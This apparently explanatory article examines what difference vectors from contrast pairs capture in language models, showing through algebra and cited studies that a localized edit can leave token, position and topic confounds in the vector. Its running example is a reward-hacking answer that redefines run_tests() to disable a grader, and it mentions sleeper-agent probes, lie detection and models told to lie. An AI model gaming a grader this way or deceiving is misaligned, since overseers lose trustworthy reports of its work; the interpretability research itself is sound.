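# What a difference vector encodes when contrast pairs differ only in a localized edit

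## Contrast pairs, difference vectors and the question of what they measure

A difference vector is a list of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activity to locate a concept, such as honesty, refusal or cheating. They write contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that should differ only in whether the concept is present. They run each text through the model, record some of the numbers it computes internally, subtract one text's numbers from its partner's, and average the differences over the pairs. They usually name the vector after the concept.

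The method requires few resources, and AI developers use it on products they release. According to Hua's post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic researchers used it, among other tools, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025 to reduce how often the model wrote that it might be under test. The two texts in one of their pairs differed by a single word, which labeled the scenario as fictional in one text and real in the other. A localized edit like this changes only a few adjacent words. If every pair contains the same kind of localized edit, the vector may represent the concept the researchers had in mind, or it may represent only the edit.

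### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or marks such as brackets and line breaks. For each token it computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in a small model such as Llama 2 7B.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which update these vectors in a series of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the process as a running sum. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector after layer 20 equals the starting vector plus the outputs of the first 20 layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are called activations. The starting vector depends on the token and its position in the text (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*,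 2025). Within the layers, attention adds information from earlier tokens, and the multilayer perceptron works on one token at a time. The activation at a token can therefore depend on that token and earlier ones, but not on later ones. If the two texts in a pair are the same up to the edit, their activations are also the same up to that point.

Difference vectors also rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's activation space, so that moving along the direction means more or less of the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this as unproven in general. There is decent evidence that it holds for some concepts, but also known counterexamples.

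### The recipe

1. Write *n* contrast pairs. Call the text that has the concept xᵢ⁺ and its partner xᵢ⁻.
2. Run both texts through the model. Choose a layer and a read position, meaning the token or set of tokens whose activations to keep, and write h(x) for the activation found there. With several tokens, take their average.
3. Subtract within each pair: dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻).
4. Average the results over all pairs.

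The difference vector is then

v = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻) ]

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known form of the recipe in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Each of their texts was a multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter. One text in each pair ended in the letter for the behaviour of interest and the other in the letter for its opposite, and they read the activations at that letter. An earlier method had used a single pair, but they argued that using hundreds of pairs leaves less noise in the vector. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a variant, representation engineering, that replaces the average with a principal component analysis of the pair differences and by default reads at the last token.

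Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the partners at random would leave v unchanged. Pairing does affect which texts go into the two groups. Some researchers do without it. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) average over passages that show a behaviour and subtract the average over their whole dataset.

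### Detecting and steering

To use v as a detector, we record a new text's activation h at the same layer and read position and project it onto v, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score means that the activation lies far along the direction, and we classify the text by comparing its score with a threshold. It helps to subtract the overall mean of the activations from h first, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) does. If the two groups are equal in size, a score of zero then falls exactly halfway between the two groups' mean scores.

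A detector of this sort is a simple case of a probe, a classifier (usually linear) that researchers train on activations to predict a label. They usually measure its quality by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For example, four cheating answers and five honest ones give 20 comparisons, and if the cheating answer scores higher in 18 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses AUROC this way to compare passing and failing attempts at the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means that the detector tends to score negative examples above positive ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one existing lie detector came close to a perfect score on three tests but got 0.171 on another, with the same underlying model.

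Steering means adding the vector to the model's activations as it runs, to change its output. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) write the new activation as h + α·v, where α sets the strength and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. In their example of steering that goes too far, a user asks a model steered with a happiness vector to comfort someone whose dog has died, and the model calls the loss a joyful occasion.

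The two uses can work together. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues built a vector for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a proxy for the real goal without achieving what its designers intended. At each token of the model's reasoning, they computed the activation's projection onto this vector and subtracted only the part above a threshold.

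Researchers also use concept erasure, which alters activations so that no linear classifier can recover a given label from them, and then check whether the model's behaviour changes. One method is to fit a probe, remove its direction from the activations, and repeat until new probes can't recover the label.

A good score on any of these measures is weaker evidence of what a vector means than it seems. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and others on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The contrast pair was a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The resulting vector identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid attributed this to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions would have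 separated them. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the vector captured the model's knowledge of its own bad intentions.

### An example: one line that defeats the grader

Suppose a grader for programming exercises calls `run_tests()` and accepts an answer unless that function raises an error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a training environment with this kind of weakness, where a model can overwrite the tests that evaluate it. One exercise asks for the largest number in a list. The honest answer is the first five lines below, and the cheating answer adds the sixth.

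```python
def largest(nums):
    best = nums[0]
    for n in nums:
        best = max(best, n)
    return best
def run_tests(): pass
```

The sixth line replaces the grader's function with one that does nothing, so it never fails. Someone could write a few hundred such pairs for different exercises, follow the recipe, and name the resulting vector "cheating". The post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports a "hacking vector" made in much this way, from 20 pairs of cheating and clean solutions.

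The `run_tests()` pairs are appealing because the two answers share the same exercise and style, and their solutions are of the same quality, since the first five lines are equally correct in both. If someone instead pulled 300 cheating answers and 300 honest ones from a model's logs, the cheating answers would probably come from harder exercises, and they might be longer, carry more comments or sound more hesitant. Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, wording, answer format and task framing among the things that commonly differ between the two sides, and any of these can end up in the vector.

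Researchers use such minimal pairs in the hope that whatever the two texts share will cancel when their activations are subtracted. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) are unusually confident of this in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*. They took 150,000 pairs in English, Chinese and Russian, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence ("The dog barks", "The dog bark"), and subtracted the activations in 104 models. They write that the difference mainly captures the grammatical phenomenon at issue, because everything else in the two sentences is "guaranteed to be identical" and so cancels. Panickssery and colleagues similarly expected that changing only the answer letter would isolate the behaviour while "canceling out other confounding variables". *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) still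 uses such pairs, building its emotion vector from sentences about 100 subjects, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", that differ only in the last word.

### Four confounds

Subtraction can remove only what the two texts share. A confound here is anything besides the intended concept that differs between the two sides as regularly as the concept does. The `run_tests()` pairs have at least four: surface position, token identity, edit locality and task content.

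The added line is always at the end. If the read position is the final token, every subtraction compares the end of a superfluous line with the end of a return statement. The resulting vector might respond to any answer that continues past its natural end, including one that adds a harmless print statement. Position can also matter in less artificial data. Meek and colleagues found that their vectors for hacking and for openly declining to hack pointed partly in the same direction, and they suspect this is because both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model finishes its turn.

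The difference vector may also encode token identity, because the same few words appear in every cheating answer and in no honest one, and words affect activations apart from what they mean. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) isolated this word-form effect for 62 words by subtracting the average activation of each word's synonyms from the word's own. Removing 20 dimensions, at most 1 percent of the space, cut the paper's measure of the effect by 37 to 51 percent. Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar in their own pairs, where activations always separated by answer letter, A or B, but separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. They could distinguish the two because the letter and the behaviour did not always go together. The `run_tests()` pairs don't allow this, since the same words always accompany the cheating.

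However, a set of texts can be easy to sort by vocabulary and still yield a vector that depends on more than a few words. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors from matched stories, 200 for each side of a concept, and found that vocabulary alone separated the two sides with a median AUROC of 0.986 over 1,036 concept pairs. Yet when it masked the most distinctive words in ten of those pairs, most of the vectors kept roughly the same direction. This result does not carry over to a localized edit, because a story also conveys its concept through plot and dialogue. Masking the distinctive words in a `run_tests()` pair makes the two answers nearly identical, so there is little difference left for a vector to encode.

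Edit locality is easier to overlook. Fewer than ten tokens differ, all next to each other and unrelated to the code above them. Real cheating can be more integrated with the code. In the tasks that Meek and colleagues studied, a model can pass a faulty test by hard-coding a special answer for it, and it could work several such exceptions into the body of a solution. No pair in the example contains that kind of cheating, so v might measure the presence of an unrelated fragment. The edit also makes the cheating answer longer every time, so v might measure length. Wang and colleagues, whose texts are lists of clue words, discard pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens to avoid this problem.

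Task content belongs on the list because the sixth line introduces testing, a subject the honest answer never mentions, even though both answers solve the same exercise. A vector for "this text is about tests" would fit the pairs, but it would also give a high score to an engineer who writes an honest test suite. Because every pair consists of code, we can't tell from these pairs whether v would respond to a student who copies an essay or a company that falsifies its accounts.

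The vector may well encode some of each of these along with cheating, but the pairs cannot show how much of each it contains. The labels "cheats" and "ends with a new definition of `run_tests()`" agree on every text in the set, which is called perfect aliasing, and they would still agree if the set had a thousand more pairs of the same design.

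## What subtraction cancels and what it leaves behind

A little algebra shows why the `run_tests()` pairs cannot separate cheating from the added line. Take pair *i* and subtract the honest answer's activation from the cheating answer's. We can write the difference as a sum of four parts:

dᵢ = c + t + p + mᵢ

Here c is the change from the answer being a cheat, t is the change from the edit's wording, and p is the change from the edit's place at the end and the extra length. The term mᵢ is an interaction with the task, since the same line may affect the activation a little differently after an exercise on sorting than after one on bank accounts. Only mᵢ has an index, because every pair has the same edit in the same place. The sizes of all four terms depend on the read position.

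Subtraction cancels whatever the exercise contributes equally to both activations. But a transformer is not a linear function of its input, so the shared text can still change the effect of the edit, and this change remains in the difference as mᵢ.

### What averaging removes

Averaging over n pairs gives

v = c + t + p + (1/n) · Σᵢ mᵢ

We can assume that the interactions average to zero over many exercises, since any constant remainder would belong in one of the other parts. If they are independent and each has a length of 2, their average over n pairs has a typical length of 2/√n, which is 0.63 for ten pairs and 0.06 for a thousand. Averaging doesn't change the sum c + t + p, so more pairs with the same edit only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

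*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, reports how quickly this happens. Using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, Braun compared vectors from small samples of pairs with vectors from 500 pairs. He measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In most of the sets, 100 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.9 and 150 pairs for one above 0.95. A vector can therefore be stable with relatively few pairs, but stability only means that the mᵢ have averaged out.

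The recipe returns a single vector, the sum c + t + p. Adding any vector to c and subtracting it from t leaves this sum unchanged, so the terms are perfectly aliased and no calculation on these pairs can separate them.

### A worked example

Suppose the three fixed parts are perpendicular to one another, and c has length 1, t has length 3 and p has length 0.5. (These lengths are invented, but the recipe allows them.) With enough pairs to make the interactions negligible, v has length √(1² + 3² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.20. Its cosine with c is 1/3.20, or about 0.31.

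The dot product of v with c is 1, and its dot product with t is 9. A detector that uses v would therefore score an honest text containing the same words far higher than a cheating text in different words. It would still look excellent on the original pairs, because the words and the cheating always occur together there.

If the pairs contain K wordings of the cheat in equal numbers, and the token parts of these wordings are perpendicular to each other and each of length 3, the average of the token parts has length 3/√K. The token part therefore shrinks as K grows, while the concept part doesn't.

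| Unrelated wordings | Length of the averaged token part | Cosine of v with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.89 |

The cosine cannot pass 0.89 because every edit is still at the end of the answer. Even with a token part of zero, v equals c + p, so the cosine is 1/√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.89. To raise it further, a researcher would have to vary the position and length of the edits as well. The table doesn't include the number of pairs, which matters much less than the number of wordings. Sixteen wordings with 20 pairs each do much better than one wording with 10,000 pairs.

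Averaging also works less well if the wordings are related. Sixteen ways of disabling a Python grader might all contain the word "test", and their token parts would then share a component that averaging cannot remove. If every pair of token parts has a cosine of 0.5, the averaged token part never gets shorter than about 2.1, and the cosine with the concept stays below 0.42 however many wordings the researcher writes.

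### What pairing contributes

Shuffling the partners leaves v unchanged, because the sum over pairs splits into one sum for each group:

(1/n) · Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ − (1/n) · Σᵢ bᵢ

For example, suppose one entry of the activation is 5, 9 and 4 for three positive texts, and 3, 8 and 1 for their partners. The differences are 2, 1 and 3, with a mean of 2. If we shuffle the partners to 8, 1 and 3, the differences become −3, 8 and 1, but the mean is still 2.

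Pairing balances the content of the two groups. Each exercise occurs once on each side, so its contribution cancels exactly, even with only a few pairs. If a researcher instead drew 300 exercises at random for each side, and exercises typically moved the activation by 10 units, the leftover difference in content would typically have length 10 · √(2/300) ≈ 0.8, nearly as long as the concept part in the worked example. More texts would reduce this random imbalance, but not a systematic one.

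Subtraction cancels what the two sides of a contrast pair share, apart from interactions, but balancing the pair on content isolates the behaviour only if nothing else differs. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) write in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that subtraction isolates the behaviour because it cancels whatever a pair shares. In their deception pairs, however, the system prompt calls the assistant "honest" on one side and "deceptive" on the other, so the same change of word occurs in every pair. They exclude that word from the tokens they read, but later tokens can still carry information about it.

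A theorem about difference vectors can lead to the same mistake. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the mean difference is the best single vector for turning negative activations into positive ones, in the sense that it minimises the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖², the squared distance between the shifted negative activation and its positive partner. This follows because an average minimises squared error. They also compared it with three other methods on seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, and it had the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal, it reached 90 percent, while the others reached between 64 and 80.

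However, the vector is optimal for the pairs the researcher supplies. In the worked example, the best way to turn an honest activation into a cheating one is to add c + t + p, because the cheating answers have an extra line with those words at the end. Im and Li stress that the result depends on the dataset.

### Agreement among the pairs

Pairing leaves the mean unchanged, but it lets researchers examine the individual differences. Even if these point in roughly the same direction, the pairs may not have captured one coherent concept. Researchers usually measure this agreement by the average cosine between each dᵢ and v.

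The worked example shows why this inference fails. Suppose each interaction has length 2 and is perpendicular to everything else. A single difference then has length √(10.25 + 4) ≈ 3.77, and its cosine with v is 3.20/3.77, or 0.85. If we remove the concept, so that the edit has nothing to do with cheating, the cosine is still 0.84, because almost all of the agreement comes from the repeated words.

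Better pairs can have lower agreement, so choosing between sets of pairs by agreement can select the worse set. With 16 unrelated wordings, v's cosine with the concept rises from 0.31 to 0.74, but agreement among the pairs drops from 0.85 to 0.36 because each pair now has a token part that most of the others lack.

Across the 36 question sets, Braun found that sets with higher agreement among their pair differences had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way. This happened on about a third of all questions, and on between 3 and 50 percent of the questions in individual sets. A typical pair difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector in the sets that responded best to steering and more than four times as long in the sets that responded worst, which suggests that the differences in the worst sets largely cancelled one another.

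These comparisons hold the type of edit fixed. Every pair in every set ends in one of two answer tokens, so a difference in agreement between two sets probably reflects the behaviour rather than the edit. Braun suspects that agreement and steerability both depend on how well a single direction represents the behaviour in the model.

The thesis also compares different edits for the same behaviour. Braun built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt, some of which put an instruction before the question, encouraging the behaviour on one side of the pair and discouraging it on the other. Agreement rose sharply with these instructions. For two kinds of prompt that used them without filling in an answer, vectors from as few as ten pairs were almost the same as the full ones. Yet no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest. The decomposition would lead us to expect this,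 since an instruction that recurs from pair to pair is a large shared edit. Braun warns, however, that all the tests used the original question format, which may have favoured vectors from that format.

For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so the least similar pair was almost perpendicular.

The length of v is no better a guide than agreement. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the size of the gap between positive and negative activations across 50 behaviours. Braun found that a different quantity, the gap divided by the spread of the activations, did predict steerability. v may be long simply because its token part is long.

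### Why a trained probe points elsewhere

Researchers sometimes check a difference vector by training a probe on the same activations and comparing the two directions. The directions can differ even when the data contain no confound, as Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark explain in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023).

Suppose, for example, that activations have two entries, and that true statements add (1, 0) while false ones subtract it. A second feature, such as formality, adds z · (1, 1), where z varies around zero and is unrelated to truth. True statements then have activations (1 + z, z) and false ones (−1 + z, z). Formality averages out within each group, so the group means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the difference vector (2, 0) points exactly along the truth direction.

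The truth direction is not the best detector of truth, though. Reading the first entry gives 1 + z or −1 + z, which can have the wrong sign when formality outweighs truth. Subtracting the second entry from the first always gives exactly 1 or −1. A probe trained to classify will therefore learn a direction close to (1, −1), tilted 45 degrees from the truth direction to avoid interference from formality.

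The same tilt makes it a worse steering vector. Since (1, −1) equals 2 · (1, 0) − (1, 1), adding it to an activation increases truth but also reduces formality.

A classifier can correct the difference vector for the spread of the data by using Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the group means and Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, finds this direction if the data are unlimited and both groups have the same covariance.

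Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the activation, from its probe vector, whose dot product with the activation reads the feature off. For accurate reading, the probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors, but it need not point along its own feature's representation vector. They construct cases in which a feature's two vectors are almost perpendicular, while the representation vectors of different features nearly coincide. These cases need long vectors. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and reading is accurate, a feature's two vectors must nearly align.

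Marks and Tegmark measured how much this matters for steering. They took statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", shifted the activations, and recorded how far the model's output moved from false to true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels a false statement true as confidently as it does a true one. In Llama 2 13B, a difference vector from statements about cities scored 0.77 and a logistic regression direction from the same statements scored 0.13, even though both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The advantage nearly disappeared in the 70B model, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

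In one of their controls, a difference vector built from likely and unlikely text, with no labels for truth, scored 0.70 in the 13B model. They point out that truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements. The experiment could therefore hardly distinguish a vector for likely text from a vector for truth.

Bajwa and Poesio tested both kinds of direction on deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, all in Llama 3.1 8B. For the first two behaviours, logistic regression was better at detection and the mean difference was better at steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. Unusually, 29 percent of the candid answers in their sycophancy data agreed with the user, because the user was right. A direction that captured only agreement would misclassify those answers.

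Neither method solves the problem with the `run_tests()` pairs. A probe can correct for formality because formality varies independently of the label, but it can't correct for the words of the edit, which match the label in every example. Disagreement between a probe and a difference vector is therefore not evidence of a confound, and agreement doesn't rule one out.

### What a pair would need to isolate a concept

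In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) set out formal conditions for pairs that isolate a concept. They define a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, and they call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely regardless of the other's value. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both.

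Let W be the intended concept and Z any concept separable from it. Let λ₀ and λ₁ be the model's final activations for two contexts, from which it computes the probabilities of the next word. The pair must satisfy

P(W = 1 | λ₁) / P(W = 1 | λ₀) > 1

P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀), for every such Z

The first line means that the second context makes the intended concept more likely in the model's output. Cancelling P(W) turns the second line into P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀), so given the value of the intended concept, the edit must not change the probability of any separable concept. The paper's example pair is "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". If the differences λ₁ − λ₀ for all such pairs point in one direction, that direction represents the concept.

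The `run_tests()` pairs fail the second condition. Whether the next words are about testing is separable from cheating, since people write honest test suites and also cheat on essays. The added line almost certainly makes words about testing more likely, whether or not the model goes on to cheat. It probably also changes the chance of a blank line, another function definition or the end of the answer. The condition covers every separable concept, so a single failure disqualifies the pair.

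It is also a condition on the pairs, and a researcher cannot verify it by inspecting the vector. Park and colleagues acknowledge that suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find. They worked mainly with pairs of single words instead, such as "king" and "queen", and took the vectors that Llama 2 7B uses to score each word as a possible output. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words aligned with each other more closely than differences between random words did. They used the differences between paired words to derive steering directions for the final activations.

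*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair of words can correspond to several concepts, and that truthfulness has no particular word pairs. The theory gives a clear standard for a good pair, but it leaves out the intermediate layers, where researchers usually build difference vectors, so it guarantees nothing about vectors built there.

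Park and colleagues point out that you can stretch a model's final activations in some directions and adjust the output weights to compensate, and its predictions stay exactly the same. This changes the angles between vectors, so training does not determine which directions are perpendicular. They propose a way of measuring angles that makes separable concepts perpendicular. The cosine of 0.31 in the worked example therefore depends partly on how angles are measured, although no measure can separate c from t when only their sum is known.

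### Can the effect on output settle the matter?

If the contrast pairs cannot identify the concept, a steering test may not identify it either. In such a test, researchers add the vector and check whether the model behaves as the vector's name predicts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this cannot single out one direction, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

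Their proof uses a linear approximation. Let J be the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each output score for a small change in each entry of the activation. Steering with strength α then changes the scores by α · Jv. Suppose there is a vector v₀, other than zero, for which Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ has the same effect as v. So does v plus any multiple of v₀.

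The proof has three stated assumptions: the network is smooth enough for the approximation, the prompts vary enough to distinguish different values of the trait, and steering has at least some effect on the output. These are mild, but they do not guarantee that v₀ exists. It can exist only if the rank of J, the number of independent directions that affect the output, is smaller than the number of entries in the activation. J also differs from prompt to prompt, so v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for all prompts at once. The proof tacitly assumes that J has the same null space, the set of vectors with no effect on the output, for every prompt.

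The evidence for a large null space is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations for 200 prompts and found substantial variation in only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B. They concede that they did not check whether the remaining dimensions are the ones that don't affect the output. If they took one activation per prompt, 200 prompts could show variation in at most 199 dimensions in any model.

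They also built steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and added random perpendicular vectors to them. This changed classifiers' ratings of the resulting texts by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen 2.5 3B, below the 0.2 conventionally treated as negligible. In a separate test, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attributed to noisier classifiers.

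The raw output scores are evidence against the claim of equivalence. An added vector as long as v moved the next-token scores 54 to 105 percent as much as v did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different ratio, which compares this movement with the gap between steering with v and steering with a random vector. But v and a random vector of equal length are about √2 times as far apart as v and v plus a perpendicular vector, so a model equally sensitive in all directions would give a ratio of about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73. Those for Llama are between 0.47 and 0.68, so Llama may be less sensitive in some directions. The more likely explanation for the small classifier effects is that the added vectors changed the output in ways the classifiers did not measure.

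If part of a vector has no effect on the output, steering can't reveal it. So if the token part t has no effect, c + t steers exactly as c does, and successful steering doesn't show that the vector is free of t. Researchers still know the difference vector itself, because they compute it directly from the activations. The problem only weakens what they can infer about the vector's meaning from its effect.

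### Different from what?

A difference vector also depends on which texts are subtracted. If μ⁺ is the mean for the cheating answers and μ_B is the mean for a comparison set B, the vector is μ⁺ − μ_B. Replacing B with another comparison set B′ changes the vector by μ_B − μ_B′, even though the cheating answers are the same. "The cheating vector" is therefore an incomplete description unless the comparison set is also named.

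Adding a harmless last line, such as a print statement, to every honest answer in the `run_tests()` pairs makes both sides continue past the return statement, so p cancels if the lines are equally long. But the new line has a token part of its own, u, so the vector becomes c + t − u. If u also has length 3 and is perpendicular to the rest, the cosine with the concept falls from 0.31 to 1/√19 ≈ 0.23, because u is a larger confound than p. The extra line helps only when the wordings vary on both sides. With 64 wordings on each side, the cosine is 0.88, compared with 0.85 without the extra line, and it is no longer capped at 0.89.

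Subtraction can also remove part of what the researcher wanted. The happy and sad chef sentences in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* both describe an emotional state, so whatever the model encodes about emotion in general cancels. The difference vector may distinguish happiness from sadness but not an emotional sentence from a neutral one. A comparison with "a chef is tall" would keep the general emotional content but also introduce the difference between moods and physical traits.

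For each scene in the paper's image pairs, an image model generates a baseline picture and then makes two edited versions of it, one toward each pole. The pair consists of these two versions, so subtraction can cancel the traces that any edit leaves. In the `run_tests()` pairs, only the cheating answer is edited, so "edited" is another label that fits the vector.

*AmbiSteer* (2026) looks for a direction that makes a model acknowledge an ambiguous question instead of settling on one interpretation. Freely written responses of the two kinds resemble what the model will produce in use, but they also differ in length and wording. A more controlled contrast avoids these differences but is less like ordinary text. The paper tests both constructions because it was unclear in advance whether realism or control matters more for steering.

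## How the place where activations are read changes the vector

The sizes of c, t and p depend on the read position, so the same contrast pairs can give very different vectors at different tokens.

### Following an edit from left to right

Little or nothing comes after the `run_tests()` line, so to follow an edit through a text, suppose instead that two 400-token answers differ only in eight adjacent tokens near the middle. One answer has a cheat there, and the other has harmless code of the same length.

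At tokens before the edit, the difference between the two activations is exactly zero at every layer. *Let the Code LLM Edit Itself When You Edit the Code* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding assistant that stores the vectors attention needs for each token of a file. When a programmer changes a line, the vectors stored for the tokens above it remain valid for the same reason.

At the edited tokens, the starting vectors differ because the words differ. Each layer adds its output to these vectors, so the difference stays in the activations unless a later layer cancels it. The layers may also add information about cheating.

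After the edit, both answers have the same tokens again, with the same starting vectors, so any difference in their activations there must come from the edited tokens through attention. Bajwa and Poesio rely on this when they score each word of an answer for deception and attribute differences between the two answers to context rather than wording.

But attention can carry the edit's wording forward too. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained probes on the final-layer activation at a sentence's full stop, and the probes recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Reading activations after the edit removes the direct difference between the words, but may not remove all information about the wording.

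The part of the difference that attention carries to later tokens may also be small. After an edit, He et al. adjusted the stored vectors of later tokens for their new positions, but not for any change in what those tokens meant. DeepSeek-Coder models still predicted the next line about as well as after a full recomputation. These were ordinary edits to files of about 4,000 tokens. An edit that turns an honest answer into a cheat might affect later tokens more.

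### The edited tokens, the last token and the mean

Reading activations on the edited tokens biases the vector towards the identity of those tokens. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reads them at the last word, which is also the word that changes between its happy and sad chefs. That word names the concept, and the resulting vectors also steered images generated by the same models, so they probably encode more than a word form. But no word in `def run_tests(): pass` means cheating, and the line is a cheat only because of what it does to the grader.

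Many methods read activations at the last token. That token can draw on the whole text, and if it is the same in both texts of a pair, subtraction cancels the effect of its own identity. Researchers still have to check which token they are reading. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading at a fixed index often returned padding or an end-of-sequence token. The researchers switched to the closing parenthesis of the answer choice and located it separately for each model.

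If the texts end in different words, a vector read at the last token again encodes token identity. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction at the last token of each instruction, and in 71 of 75 training runs the identity of that token explained the prompts' scores. The direction also contained other information. After the researchers centred the scores among prompts with the same last token, models from the same training recipe still agreed, with a mean correlation of 0.74 across 21 recipes.

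Activations at the last token before an answer also encode the word the model is about to produce. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) told Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to lie and decoded its activations on the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. At the question mark, the late layers gave the true answer, "Canberra", but by the last formatting token they gave "Melbourne". Across many pairs of honest answers and lies like these, the cities would vary and mostly average out. But if every honest answer began with "yes" and every lie with "no", the difference between those two words would remain in the vector.

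Averaging over all tokens favours features that extend through the text, such as style or topic. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that the mean dilutes signals that are active on only a few tokens. A localized edit can still affect the difference vector if it changes the activations on the edited tokens by a large amount.

### A 400-token answer

Suppose the activations differ by 10 on each of the eight edited tokens and by 0.5 on each of the 200 tokens after them. The 192 tokens before the edit contribute nothing. (These sizes are invented.) The contributions to the mean are

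edited tokens: 8 × 10 / 400 = 0.20

later tokens: 200 × 0.5 / 400 = 0.25

The edit covers 2 percent of the answer but contributes almost as much as the other half of the text.

| Read position | Size from the edited tokens | Size from the later tokens | Confound it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited tokens | 10 | 0 | Token identity |
| Last token | 0 | 0.5 | The coming output word |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.20 | 0.25 | Length, and token identity in short texts |

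The sums assume that the differences within each group all point the same way. If the eight token differences were perpendicular to one another, they would add only 10 · √8 / 400 ≈ 0.07 to the mean. The contribution from the later shifts would shrink even more, to 0.5 · √200 / 400 ≈ 0.02. A shift on later tokens adds much to the mean only if it is consistent from token to token, as we might expect if the model keeps representing the answer as cheating.

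Text length also changes how much the edited tokens contribute relative to later ones. In a 40-token answer with eight edited tokens and 20 later ones, the edited tokens contribute 2.0 and the later ones still 0.25. The original `run_tests()` pairs have no later tokens, so the whole difference in the mean comes from the added line.

A researcher can exclude the edited tokens and average activations over only the 200 tokens that follow. The difference vector then has size 0.5 and contains no direct difference between the edited tokens, although it may still contain information about their wording that attention carried forward.

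The choice of read position can seem unimportant in benchmark results. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector, using 17 concepts and three models. The average AUROC was 0.764 for the last token and 0.770 for the mean over tokens. The first token scored 0.502, near chance as expected, because it is the same start marker in every passage.

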